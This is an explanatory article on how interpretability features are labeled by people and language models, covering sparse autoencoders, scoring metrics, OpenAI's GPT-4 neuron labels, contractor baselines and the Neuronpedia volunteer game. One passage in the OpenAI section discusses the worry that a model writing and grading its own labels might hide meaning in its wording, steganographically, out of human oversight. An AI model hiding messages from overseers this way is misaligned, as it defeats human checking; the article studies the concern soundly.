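# Human and automated labeling of interpretability features

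## What a feature label is and who can write one

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one internal unit of a neural network responds to, such as "Arabic script" or "curved lines". Labels are used in interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Because a trained network is a very large collection of numbers, researchers need an index to find the parts that deal with a given subject, and labels serve as one. Many papers call labels explanations, though a label may be only a few words long.

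At first, researchers wrote labels by hand. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the first 1,056 neurons of an image-recognition network into families, giving many of them only a few minutes' attention. Labeling by hand stopped being feasible once there were hundreds of thousands of units. In 2023, OpenAI published labels that GPT-4 had written for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a smaller language model.

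### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has one activation per token. A neuron "fires" on a word when its activation there is above zero, usually well above.

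Labels can describe more than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything in the network that turns an input into a single number. On their account, a good label lets a person approximate that function, so it has to convey which inputs raise the activation and which leave it low.

Labeling is harder when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, the same image network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images to activate it as strongly as possible and got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to them all. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model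 that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

Polysemanticity is usually explained by superposition. A network benefits from representing more features than it has neurons, and because most features are absent from most inputs, it can spread each one over several neurons without much confusion. Bricken and colleagues give a further reason that applies even without superposition. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty and guesses among three words the rest of the time, so its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and training favors this ambiguous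 neuron because the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first in order to pull the mixed meanings apart. It rewrites the list of activations in a layer, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a particular combination of neurons), and each f(x) is the activation of one feature, which is zero or positive. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations, so that only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into 131,072 in the largest. The count can reach the millions for bigger models, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.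 Like a neuron, each feature has an activation on every token and can be labeled in the same way.

SAEs do this job imperfectly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that some overlap between features remains. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes features that split, so that commas and question marks each get their own feature and punctuation in general gets none, and features that merge, so that there is one for "red triangle" and none for red or for triangles. A general feature may also fail to fire where a more specialized feature takes over, a fault known as absorption. For example, Bricken and colleagues label one feature as Arabic script, but in their random sample it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired there instead. The label is broadly right, but it would lead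 a reader to expect the feature to fire on this prefix, one of the most common pieces of Arabic text.

### From examples to a label

People and language models usually start from the same evidence, a unit's top-activating examples. To find them, a program runs a large collection of texts through the network, records the unit's activation on every token, and keeps the texts where it is highest. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI labeled GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They ran 50,000 texts and showed the top 20 to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. The notes add that the explainer did better with strong examples than with random ones. Most units fire rarely, so a random text tends to contain no evidence for a labeler to use.

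Suppose a unit activates most strongly on the last words of "the ferry tied up in the harbor", "yachts crowded the marina" and "containers waited at the port". The labeler looks for what the three words have in common. The label can't be "leisure boats" or "passengers", because neither fits the containers, so the labeler writes "places where boats dock". In a real set of examples from EleutherAI, an AI research group, the marked words include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the pattern is idioms. The group instructs the explainer to work as a person would: note a few striking tokens, write down what the texts share, list the words that the unit makes more likely to come next, and only then write the label.

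A feature's label depends on which texts the labeler sees. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes one neuron in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they opened with a date and described an event, and a collection of novels suggested a third interpretation. Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators saw a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, against 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron showed on average 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text, and arbitrary combinations of neurons yielded patterns about as often as single neurons did.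 A labeler who used only one collection would have written one confident label, with no sign that other collections showed different patterns.

### Precision, recall and correlation

To find out whether "places where boats dock" is any good, one needs new texts. Here are ten, continuing the invented case:

| What the text mentions | Fits the label? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| a harbor | yes | 8 |
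| a port | yes | 7 |
| a marina | yes | 6 |
| a jetty | yes | 0 |
| an airport gate | no | 3 |
| a railway platform | no | 2 |
| a bus stop | no | 1 |
| cooking (three texts) | no | 0 each |

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. If four texts fit the label and three of them activate the unit, precision is 0.75. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. If six texts activate the unit and three of them fit the label, recall is 0.5. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms this way. For its example label, "years between 2000 and 2003", precision falls if the unit doesn't activate on "2001", and recall falls if it activates on "pizza". Terms vary between papers, and Bricken and colleagues call recall "specificity" and precision "sensitivity".

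Both measures treat a faint activation and a strong one alike. The correlation coefficient takes strength into account. Let a be the activation on each input and c the label's prediction, which may be 1 for "fits" and 0 for "does not fit", or a number in between. Then

correlation = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) ÷ (spread of a × spread of c),

where spread means the standard deviation. The result is 1 when prediction and activation rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. For the ten texts it is 0.69. A wider label, "places where boats, planes, trains or buses stop", raises precision to 0.86 and recall to 1, and yet the correlation drops to 0.59, because the wider label puts a bus stop on a level with a harbor. So the measures can disagree about which of two labels is better, and a labeler who could say "harbors strongly, other stopping places weakly"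 would beat both.

If someone checks the original label against only the top three texts, all three fit and the label looks perfect. The check leaves out the jetty, the gate, the platform and the bus stop. "Places" or even "nouns" would also have passed. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking raters whether a label fits the most strongly activating inputs measures only recall. In their illustration, a neuron fires on the dogs and the cat in a set of six animal pictures, and the label "animal" gets full marks for recall although its precision is only 0.5. They also tested real units. Starting from correct labels, they marked random extra inputs as fitting until each label covered twice as many, and counted how often each measure got worse. Recall never got worse, while correlation over the whole set of inputs got worse for more than 99 percent of units.

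Adding a few random texts does little to fix the problem. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 on a test set with equal numbers of each year. A check on five top examples and five random ones will expose the error only if at least one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in ten thousand contains it, the chance is about one in two thousand.

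Another difficulty is that a label may fit a feature's strong activations but not its weak ones. In the data Bricken and colleagues used, Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of all tokens but 81 percent of those on which their Arabic feature is active. That share is 98 percent where the activation is above 5 and 25 percent where the feature is barely active. The correlation between the feature and a simple automatic test for Arabic script was 0.74. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning until one looks at weaker activations. It is debatable how much weak activations matter, since strong ones have more effect on what the model does next, but a labeler who sees only the top examples cannot judge this.

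### Writing, rating and testing

"Human evaluation" can refer to writing labels or to giving ratings. A person writing a label produces a description from examples, as in the case of the harbors. A rater judges how well a finished label matches the examples, or how clear a meaning the unit itself seems to have. Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team, Adam Jermyn, blindly rate 412 slices of the activation range across neurons and SAE features. A low rating for a unit is hard to interpret, because the unit may have no clear meaning or the rater may have missed it.

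To test a label, a person decides which inputs fit it, from a set that wasn't used to write it, and a program compares those decisions with the activations. The person need not see the activations or know what a neuron is. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ask workers whether a described concept, such as a lizard, appears in a picture. A language model can replace the person. Bills and colleagues used one as a simulator, which predicts the activations from the label alone, and scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

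Skill at one of these jobs is poor evidence of skill at another. Someone who struggles to come up with the label "places where boats dock" may still reliably judge whether a text mentions a jetty.

### Which humans

The people in these studies differ as much as their jobs do. Volunteers, such as the players of Neuronpedia's labeling game, are unpaid. Crowdworkers earn a small sum per task on a platform like Amazon Mechanical Turk. Contractors work for a laboratory, which can give them longer instructions. Researchers know what sort of thing a unit tends to respond to, and unlike crowdworkers, they have the time and access to study it beyond the examples. Olah and colleagues, for instance, checked that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves by drawing artificial curves, rotating real images until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbor started, and tracing the weights leading in and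 out.

Reports of findings about "humans" should therefore name the group. When OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than humans, the human baseline came from contractors; researchers had written an earlier one. When Oikarinen and colleagues checked Mechanical Turk workers on clear-cut concepts, the workers misjudged whether a concept was present about 13 percent of the time. That error rate is useful for planning a crowdsourced test, but it is almost no help in estimating how often an interpretability researcher mislabels a feature in a language model.

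Any comparison between people and language models should answer three questions. Do people write more accurate labels from the same examples, when accuracy is measured by both precision and recall? Do they notice that a unit has several meanings when a language model gives only one? Can they validate labels in a way that an automated pipeline can't, given that the model that writes a label and the model that scores it may share the same misreading?

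## OpenAI's GPT-4 labels and its paid human writers

OpenAI's 2023 project was an early test of whether people or models write more accurate labels, and its contractors scored higher than GPT-4. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to score the labels, so the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable that scoring was.

### How GPT-4 wrote and scored a label

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI searched 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data and kept the five that activated each neuron most. (Atkinson and Feucht put the figures at 50,000 and 20, but *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also gives five.) GPT-4 was given these excerpts as a column, with one token and its activation on each line, along with a few worked examples, and produced a short label.

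GPT-4 also served as the simulator, predicting the activation on each token of a new text on a scale from 0 to 10. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a version that handles a whole text at once. The prompt lists every token with its activation marked as unknown, and the simulator assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10 for each token. The prediction is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, so a simulator that assigns 50% to 6 and 50% to 8 predicts 7.

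The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Suppose the label is "places where boats dock" and the new text contains the words "the old harbor boat ramp":

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation | Real minus its mean (3) | Simulated minus its mean (3) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| old | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| harbor | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 35 |
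| boat | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| ramp | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 50. The squared deviations add up to 80 for the real activations and 44 for the simulated ones, so the correlation is 50 ÷ √(80 × 44), or about 0.84. The score is below 1 mainly because the simulator treated "boat" as a partial match. If it had predicted 0 there, the score would have been 0.99. Doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.84, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A real score covers many more tokens, because OpenAI pooled all the tokens in a neuron's test texts into one correlation.

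Zhang and Wang point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) that random test texts can leave a label untested because most neurons fire rarely. OpenAI's published data therefore has ten test texts for each neuron, five top-activating and five random. Labels scored lower when OpenAI tested them on random texts alone.

### The ablation score

A label can predict most of a neuron's activations and still miss the ones that affect what GPT-2 writes. OpenAI's more demanding check, the ablation score, measures the effect on the output. As Atkinson and Feucht set it out, one runs GPT-2 on a text and records the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. One then runs it again, overwriting the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, and measures how far the probabilities have moved. In a further run the neuron stays fixed at its average activation throughout. The score is

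ablation score = 1 − (average shift with simulated activations ÷ average shift with the neuron at its average).

The shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If the simulated activations move GPT-2's predictions by 0.002 and the constant average moves them by 0.008, the ablation score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the label was no more useful than a constant, and a negative score means it was worse.

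The extra runs needed for ablation scoring take a lot of compute over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. Neither score is enough to determine what a neuron is for. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that activates on periods could be preparing for a capital letter at the start of the next word, or it could be counting sentences. In both cases, the label "periods" would predict the activations perfectly, and replacing them with those predictions would not change GPT-2's output.

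### What the labels scored

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-4's 307,200 labels, or roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored poorly. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reproduces a successful example, in which GPT-4 labeled neuron 131 in layer 5 as responding to citations and the neuron fired on a reference to the Testament of Moses. The average score was 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons that Chen drew from OpenAI's release. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations, and 0.16 to less than 3 percent.

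Scores were lower in the later layers of GPT-2 XL, which has 48, and most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are in the early layers. OpenAI thought that later layers may be harder to explain, which could also be why the method worked poorly on larger models. It also said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. To find more interesting ones, the team compared GPT-4's labels with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token and ignores context. According to the contributions list of Bills and colleagues, Dan Mossing found many of the less trivial neurons this way, including neurons for similes.

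A low score, like a low rating, can be due to the label or to the neuron, and there is evidence for both. OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, running them through GPT-2 and letting GPT-4 revise the label, so some of the original labels could have been better. More capable explainers also wrote higher-scoring labels. Evidence that the neuron matters comes from an experiment in which OpenAI changed the unit. It started with a random combination of neurons in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the combination to correlate better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting units scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for ordinary neurons in that layer. OpenAI had tuned the units for this same score, which inflates the average, but the result shows that GPT-4 could write a high-scoring label when the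 unit allowed one.

These results all concern GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and the procedure was expensive even then. EleutherAI later estimated that labeling 1.5 million features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own.

### The contractors

OpenAI's contractors wrote the baseline labels and also evaluated labels. Steven Bills built the interfaces for collecting their answers and analyzed the results. Nick Cammarata and William Saunders had set up the earlier researcher baselines. Rajan Troll supplied a human baseline for the "neuron puzzles", invented activation patterns whose right answers OpenAI had decided in advance.

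OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how large the contractors' lead over GPT-4 was, so the result shows little more than that the contractors ranked higher. A narrow lead would mean that GPT-4 was nearly as good as paid writers in 2023, while a wide one would suggest that the contractors saw something in the examples that GPT-4 regularly missed.

The contractors' judgments also helped address the concern that, when GPT-4 both writes a label and predicts activations from it, the label could work through wording that means little to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this steganography, the term for hiding a message inside an ordinary text. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* raises the related worry that OpenAI was using a stronger model to explain a weaker one, which is a problem if nobody knows whether the stronger model is trustworthy. OpenAI found that people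 preferred the labels with higher scores, which makes hidden messages unlikely. The preference is weaker evidence that the labels were accurate, since a person can prefer a label that fits the examples on the screen without knowing how the neuron behaves elsewhere.

### What a model's grades say about human labels

The same simulation score was used to evaluate the contractors' labels and GPT-4's, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. GPT-4 may predict activations more accurately from labels in its own style. If so, the contractors' real advantage was larger than the measured one. But the contractors may also have written plain, broad labels that happened to suit the simulator, in which case some of their measured advantage came from the scoring method and not from better labels.

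The scores may understate careful work because the simulator may overlook a condition that a label states. One of OpenAI's neuron puzzles involves a neuron that fires on language about stopping or preventing something, but only where the text negates it. Suppose a test contains two negated cases such as "won't stop", two plain cases such as "please stop", and two unrelated words, and the neuron's activation is 10 on the negated cases and 0 on everything else. A label that states the condition exactly should score 1. If the simulator overlooks the condition and predicts 10 for all four cases of stopping, the correlation is 0.5, which is also the score of the vaguer label "words about stopping", so the person who noticed the negation gets no credit for it.

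It is unclear how often this happened, but the conditions for it existed. Larger simulators did better but did not reach human performance, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao in their contributions list with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. Players on Neuronpedia later made similar complaints about a model scorer, and one commented on "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's labels and found serious errors even near the top of the ranking.

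Evidence from a different task gives more support for using models in place of human graders. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people and language models simulated a model by reading its explanation of one of its answers and inferring how it would answer related questions. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and GPT-3 did markedly worse. But this task is coarser than predicting a number for every token in a text, so GPT-4 could be good at it and still be mediocre at token-level prediction.

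Chen measured how much the choice of grader matters for OpenAI's data. The study kept GPT-4's labels and test texts for the 400 sampled neurons but replaced the simulator, once with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and once with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options. It also tested predictions made without the label.

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
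| Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4's labels | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 with its own labels, as published | 0.160 |
| Jev with GPT-4's labels | 0.197 |
| Jev with shuffled labels | 0.017 |
| "Active" throughout the five top-activating texts, no label | 0.227 |
| The true average activation of each text, no label | 0.288 |

Jev's score collapses when the labels are shuffled and it is given the wrong one, so the right labels do contain information about the neurons. But the same labels score from 0.125 to 0.197 depending on the grader, so the choice of grader could also substantially affect a comparison between human and GPT-4 labels.

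The label-free predictions point to a weakness in the test. Half of the texts contain a strong activation and most of the others don't, so a simulator gets much of the available correlation just by telling the two groups apart, without finding the word that activates the neuron. Predicting activity on the five top-activating texts beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons, though GPT-4 didn't know which texts were which, and Chen devised the rule after seeing the data. A label that gives the general topic of a text can therefore do well on such a test, and a label that identifies the exact word may score little higher. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4, 0.027 of 0.037, came from separating texts. Jev had no lead by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations.

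So the contractors may have scored better because they read the words that activate a neuron more closely, or because they better understood what the surrounding texts were about, but the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Prompt formats and human ratings

The format of the examples also affects a labeler's result. Lee and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's column of tokens and numbers was hard for both models and people to read, and that it wasted space because it took four times as many tokens as the text itself. In October 2023 they compared it with four alternatives. "Summary" gives the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. "Highlight" puts square brackets around those tokens in the text. A third format combines the brackets with the list, and the fourth adds the activation values.

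Lee and colleagues tested the formats with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers. They used a version of GPT-3.5 for simulation because OpenAI's API did not provide the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. Five of them also rated the labels from 1 to 5 against the neuron's displayed activations, without knowing which format had produced which label. Each rated one neuron per layer, for a total of 240 evaluations per explainer. They did not hire crowdworkers because they thought judging a description takes close attention and expertise. The table gives the results for neurons with an original OpenAI score above 0.35.

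| Format | Tokens per prompt | GPT-3.5 labels: simulation score | GPT-3.5 labels: human rating | GPT-4 labels: simulation score | GPT-4 labels: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
| Highlight and summary, with values | 1,360 | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

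With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the same format came out best, and the same one worst, in both the human ratings and the simulator scores. The web page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* includes examples of rated labels. For neuron 818 in layer 36, GPT-3.5 wrote "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" when given the original format, and the raters gave this label 1.4. With the summary format it wrote "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'", which got 4.8. The first label apparently described the topic of a few excerpts instead of the one short word on which the neuron fired.

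With GPT-4 as the explainer, the format made no significant difference to either measure, so the awkward column of numbers probably does not explain why GPT-4 did worse than the contractors. The column may still have hurt its labels in subtle cases. One puzzle neuron responds only to historically inaccurate years, and GPT-4 missed the inaccuracy in all three attempts with the original format but caught it in all three with the summary format. The results were the same for the puzzle about negated stopping. Over all 19 puzzles, though, the summary format's average advantage was small and borderline statistically significant. Lee and colleagues compared each label with the right answer using an embedding, which represents sentences as lists of numbers, and the average similarity was 0.866 for the summary format and 0.856 for the original.

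In every format, GPT-4's labels received higher ratings than GPT-3.5's but lower simulation scores. In the summary format, the simulation score was 0.293 for GPT-3.5's labels and 0.225 for GPT-4's, a gap far larger than the standard errors of about 0.005 would explain. Perhaps the GPT-3.5 simulator could not use GPT-4's more exact wording, as with negated stopping. The raters may also have given high marks to labels that fitted the displayed examples but failed on new text. The ratings come from separate rounds, so the raters may have applied a different standard in each. If the simulator's limits caused the drop, a better labeler received a lower score, so simulation scores are a doubtful way to choose between GPT-4 and a contractor.

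## Neuronpedia's volunteer labeling game

OpenAI paid its human labelers, but in the summer of 2023 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, tried to get labels from unpaid volunteers by turning the work into an online game called Neuronpedia. Players eventually wrote over 10,000 labels, and about half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This is weak evidence about whether the volunteers or GPT-4 were better at labeling, because players could choose which neurons to label, see GPT-4's label first and try again after a low score.

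### How the game worked

Lin built the first version in about three weeks, with informal advice from William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's human baselines. It covered layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL. Lin started it with the GPT-4 labels that Bills and colleagues had released and with data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's online catalog of neurons.

Each puzzle showed a player one neuron and the texts that activated it most. The player could vote for an existing label, write a new one or skip the neuron. An advanced mode showed each label's author and score and let players test whether the neuron fired on text they typed in.

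A model gave each new label a simulation score, much as in OpenAI's project. Neuronpedia used a neuron's 20 top-activating texts, each 64 tokens long, according to its documentation for the scorer. In the documentation's test case, the label "fast animals" scores 0.89 on two short texts where activation is highest on "fox" and "leopard" and somewhat lower on "quick" and "sprints".

Each scored label cost about $0.24 during the beta, by Lin's estimate, and he paid for them himself. He therefore limited each player to three new labels a day, and soon raised the limit to ten. He hoped that millions of people would eventually play every day, as they do crosswords. At $0.24 per label, a million players each producing one scored label a day would have cost $240,000 a day.

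Later that year Lin released a full version with pixel-art characters, leaderboards and a shop. Players wrote labels in Explain Mode. In Dig Mode they judged whether existing labels were accurate, and earned "Bones", which they could spend on things like hats for a character's pet. By then the site also had some SAE features from other researchers.

On the Manifund funding page *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a visitor asked Lin why the network couldn't write the labels itself. Lin answered that he wanted human help because GPT-4's labels "aren't great". He also thought researchers could learn from how people found good labels, such as which activations they looked at and which neurons they found easy. In the longer term, he hoped to use the players' labels to train models that could label neurons accurately.

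Lin designed the game for people with no technical knowledge, but the beta probably attracted a more technical crowd. He announced it only on a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, and players at first needed an account on GitHub, a site for programmers. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what the general public would do.

### What "half beat GPT-4" means

During the beta, players wrote over 3,000 labels, and over half scored higher than GPT-4's. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) reports a later total of over 10,000 labels from users, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In a progress update on Manifund, he mentions about 20,000 labels and 10,000 verifications, but that label count may include labels written by GPT-4.

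To see what the statistic is worth, suppose that a player and GPT-4 are equally good, so that their scores on a neuron are independent draws from the same distribution. If each writes one label, the player wins half the time. If the player writes k labels and keeps the best, there are k + 1 labels in total. Each is equally likely to be the highest-scoring, and k of them are the player's, so

chance that the player wins = k ÷ (k + 1).

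A player who labels as well as GPT-4 would win 67 percent of the time with two tries and 75 percent with three. A weaker player, whose single label beats GPT-4's one time in three, can win about half the time by keeping the better of two labels.

Some players made repeated attempts. In comments on Neuronpedia, one apologized for "spamming answers" while experimenting with phrasing to get a better score. Another had submitted a second, slightly worse label because the site hadn't shown the first as beating GPT-4.

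However, the formula assumes that only a player's best label counts. Lin's totals are counts of labels, and the apologies suggest that at least some unsuccessful attempts stayed on the site. If every attempt counts, retrying lowers the player's win rate instead of raising it. Suppose a player who is as good as GPT-4 stops as soon as a label beats GPT-4's and otherwise tries once more. The player needs the second try half the time, which makes an average of 1.5 labels per neuron, and wins on two thirds of the neurons. The share of winning labels is then 0.67 ÷ 1.5, or 44 percent, because the extra attempts fall on the neurons where GPT-4's label is hard to beat.

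| Tries allowed per neuron | Winning share if only the best label counts | Winning share if every label counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% |
| 3 | 75% | 41% |

So retries could have made volunteers look better or worse than they were, depending on which attempts Lin counted. If he counted only the best attempts, a result of half means the volunteers were weaker than GPT-4. If he counted all attempts, it could mean they were somewhat stronger.

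The choice of neurons favored the players under either way of counting. Players who liked GPT-4's label could vote for it, so they had most reason to write a new one where GPT-4 had done badly. Suppose a player as good as GPT-4 writes a label only when GPT-4's score is in the lower half of the scores it usually gets on such a neuron. Half the time, the player's score is in the upper half and wins. Otherwise, both scores are in the lower half and each is equally likely to win. The player therefore wins 75 percent of the time with a single try.

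Players could also borrow from GPT-4's label. The site rejected exact duplicates, but it accepted "bananas" where someone had already written "banana". If a player changes a word or two without improving the label, the score will probably move a little up or down, and about half of such copies will win by luck. Other players may have corrected a real mistake in GPT-4's label. Such corrections are useful, but they test editing and don't show how well the player would have done from the examples alone.

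The players and GPT-4 may also have had unequal evidence. Players saw the kind of texts the scorer used, possibly the same texts, while GPT-4 had written its labels from OpenAI's few examples for each neuron.

Still, in roughly 5,000 cases, a volunteer submitted a label that an automated scorer rated above GPT-4's for the same neuron. Volunteers could therefore often improve on GPT-4's labels, even by the kind of measure OpenAI had used. To find out whether volunteers or GPT-4 labeled better overall, Lin would have had to assign neurons at random, hide GPT-4's labels, give both sides the same number of tries and test the labels on texts that neither side had seen.

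### A scorer that preferred "cat"

Lin considered the scorer one of the game's biggest flaws because it often ignored context. Suppose the top texts for a neuron contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best label is "cat with a color before it", but Lin found that "the word 'cat'" would often get a higher score.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In the text "a white cat sat", the neuron's activation is 10 on "cat" and 0 on the other words. Given the label "the word 'cat'", the simulator predicts these activations exactly. Given the longer label, it also predicts 4 on "white", because the label mentions a color. In a second text, "the old cat sat", the neuron doesn't fire. Here the simulator predicts 10 on "cat" from the short label and 0 from the longer one.

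| Label | Score on "a white cat sat" | Score on both texts |
|---|---|---|
| the word "cat" | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| cat with a color before it | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The more accurate label scores higher only if the test includes a text that mentions a cat without giving its color. Neuronpedia's scorer used only top-activating texts, which are unlikely to include one. OpenAI's published tests at least added some random texts.

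Neuronpedia gives three real examples in the scorer's documentation. For one neuron, the top-scoring label was "the word 'time'", although the texts were about spending a portion of one's time. For another, "the words 'chapter' and 'on'" scored higher than a label about the structure of written media. The third neuron fired on "she" only within the word "shelled", but GPT-4's label, "female pronouns and related phrases", scored highest, above a player's far better label.

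The "shelled" case counts in GPT-4's favor even though the volunteer was right. But the scorer's errors could also help volunteers, since anyone could learn to submit a bare keyword. One player, whose own label had the top score, commented on Neuronpedia that another user's label was better. Another complained that the leading label was "accurate by overgeneralizing". Without an independent check, it is impossible to tell whether these errors benefited GPT-4 or the volunteers more.

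Some of the keyword labels may have been correct, though. One early player advised others that many neurons respond to very specific words or phrases, while most of the automatic labels describe vague sentiments or topics. If that player was right, the volunteers succeeded partly because they read the marked words more literally than GPT-4 did. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake in the prompt-format study by Lee and colleagues.

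As remedies, Lin suggested scoring on ten top texts and ten random ones, or prompting the simulator to give more weight to context. He also wanted to train a dedicated scoring model on the players' labels. One player suggested scoring without a language model, by matching patterns of characters. A cheaper simulator would also have helped with the daily limits.

### Votes, checks and puzzles without answers

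The players could have provided a check on the scorer. By the end of the beta they had cast over 500 votes, or about one for every six labels, and had verified over 2,000 labels. But the votes were noisy because some players accidentally voted for a label when they clicked on it to read it, so Lin added a warning. The verifications tested accuracy more directly, but at the time of the full release Lin hadn't connected them to the scores in Explain Mode. One difficulty was that players would have to wait for other people to judge their labels, while a model can return a score at once.

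Players could also test a label by writing new text, which the scorer didn't do. One player wanted to know whether a unit responded to titles containing "the", and typed in a sentence about two characters from the video game Diablo, each with such a title. The unit activated on both instances of "the", though only very weakly on one. The player still couldn't explain why "Zeus" and "Obi-Wan" were among the strong examples. This kind of testing shows a player where a hypothesis fails, but it counts toward the simulation score only if the final label also predicts the unit's activations on the 20 top texts.

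Several players worried that seeing other people's labels would bias their own. One avoided looking at the suggested label until he had formed an opinion, and proposed that the game hide it by default. Lin agreed this was a risk, but had shown the labels to limit duplicates, which clutter the page and split the vote. If three players vote for "cherry", two for "banana" and two for "bananas", "cherry" wins even though most voters chose a form of "banana". He thought a better check for similar labels, perhaps by GPT-4, might allow the game to hide other players' labels.

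The hardest problem in designing the game was that no puzzle had a right answer. Lin contrasted it with Wordle, a word game with a definite solution, where players can see that a win is fair. On Neuronpedia, a player might write a good label and get a bad score, or get a neuron that no short label fits. Players who got a neuron with several meanings could only skip it or write a compromise label, and Lin acknowledged that the game didn't record why they skipped.

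Lin considered giving new players invented puzzles for practice but didn't have time to build them. If he had also mixed a few into the game, he could have estimated how often his players were right without relying on a simulator, because the answers would have been known in advance, as in OpenAI's neuron puzzles.

### The move to a research platform

In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned Neuronpedia into a platform for researchers who use SAEs. Lin later said that the game was not the most useful thing such a platform could do, because it served "one facet of a specific research question" and he wanted to support more researchers. He credits the new direction to Joseph Bloom, an independent interpretability researcher who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small.

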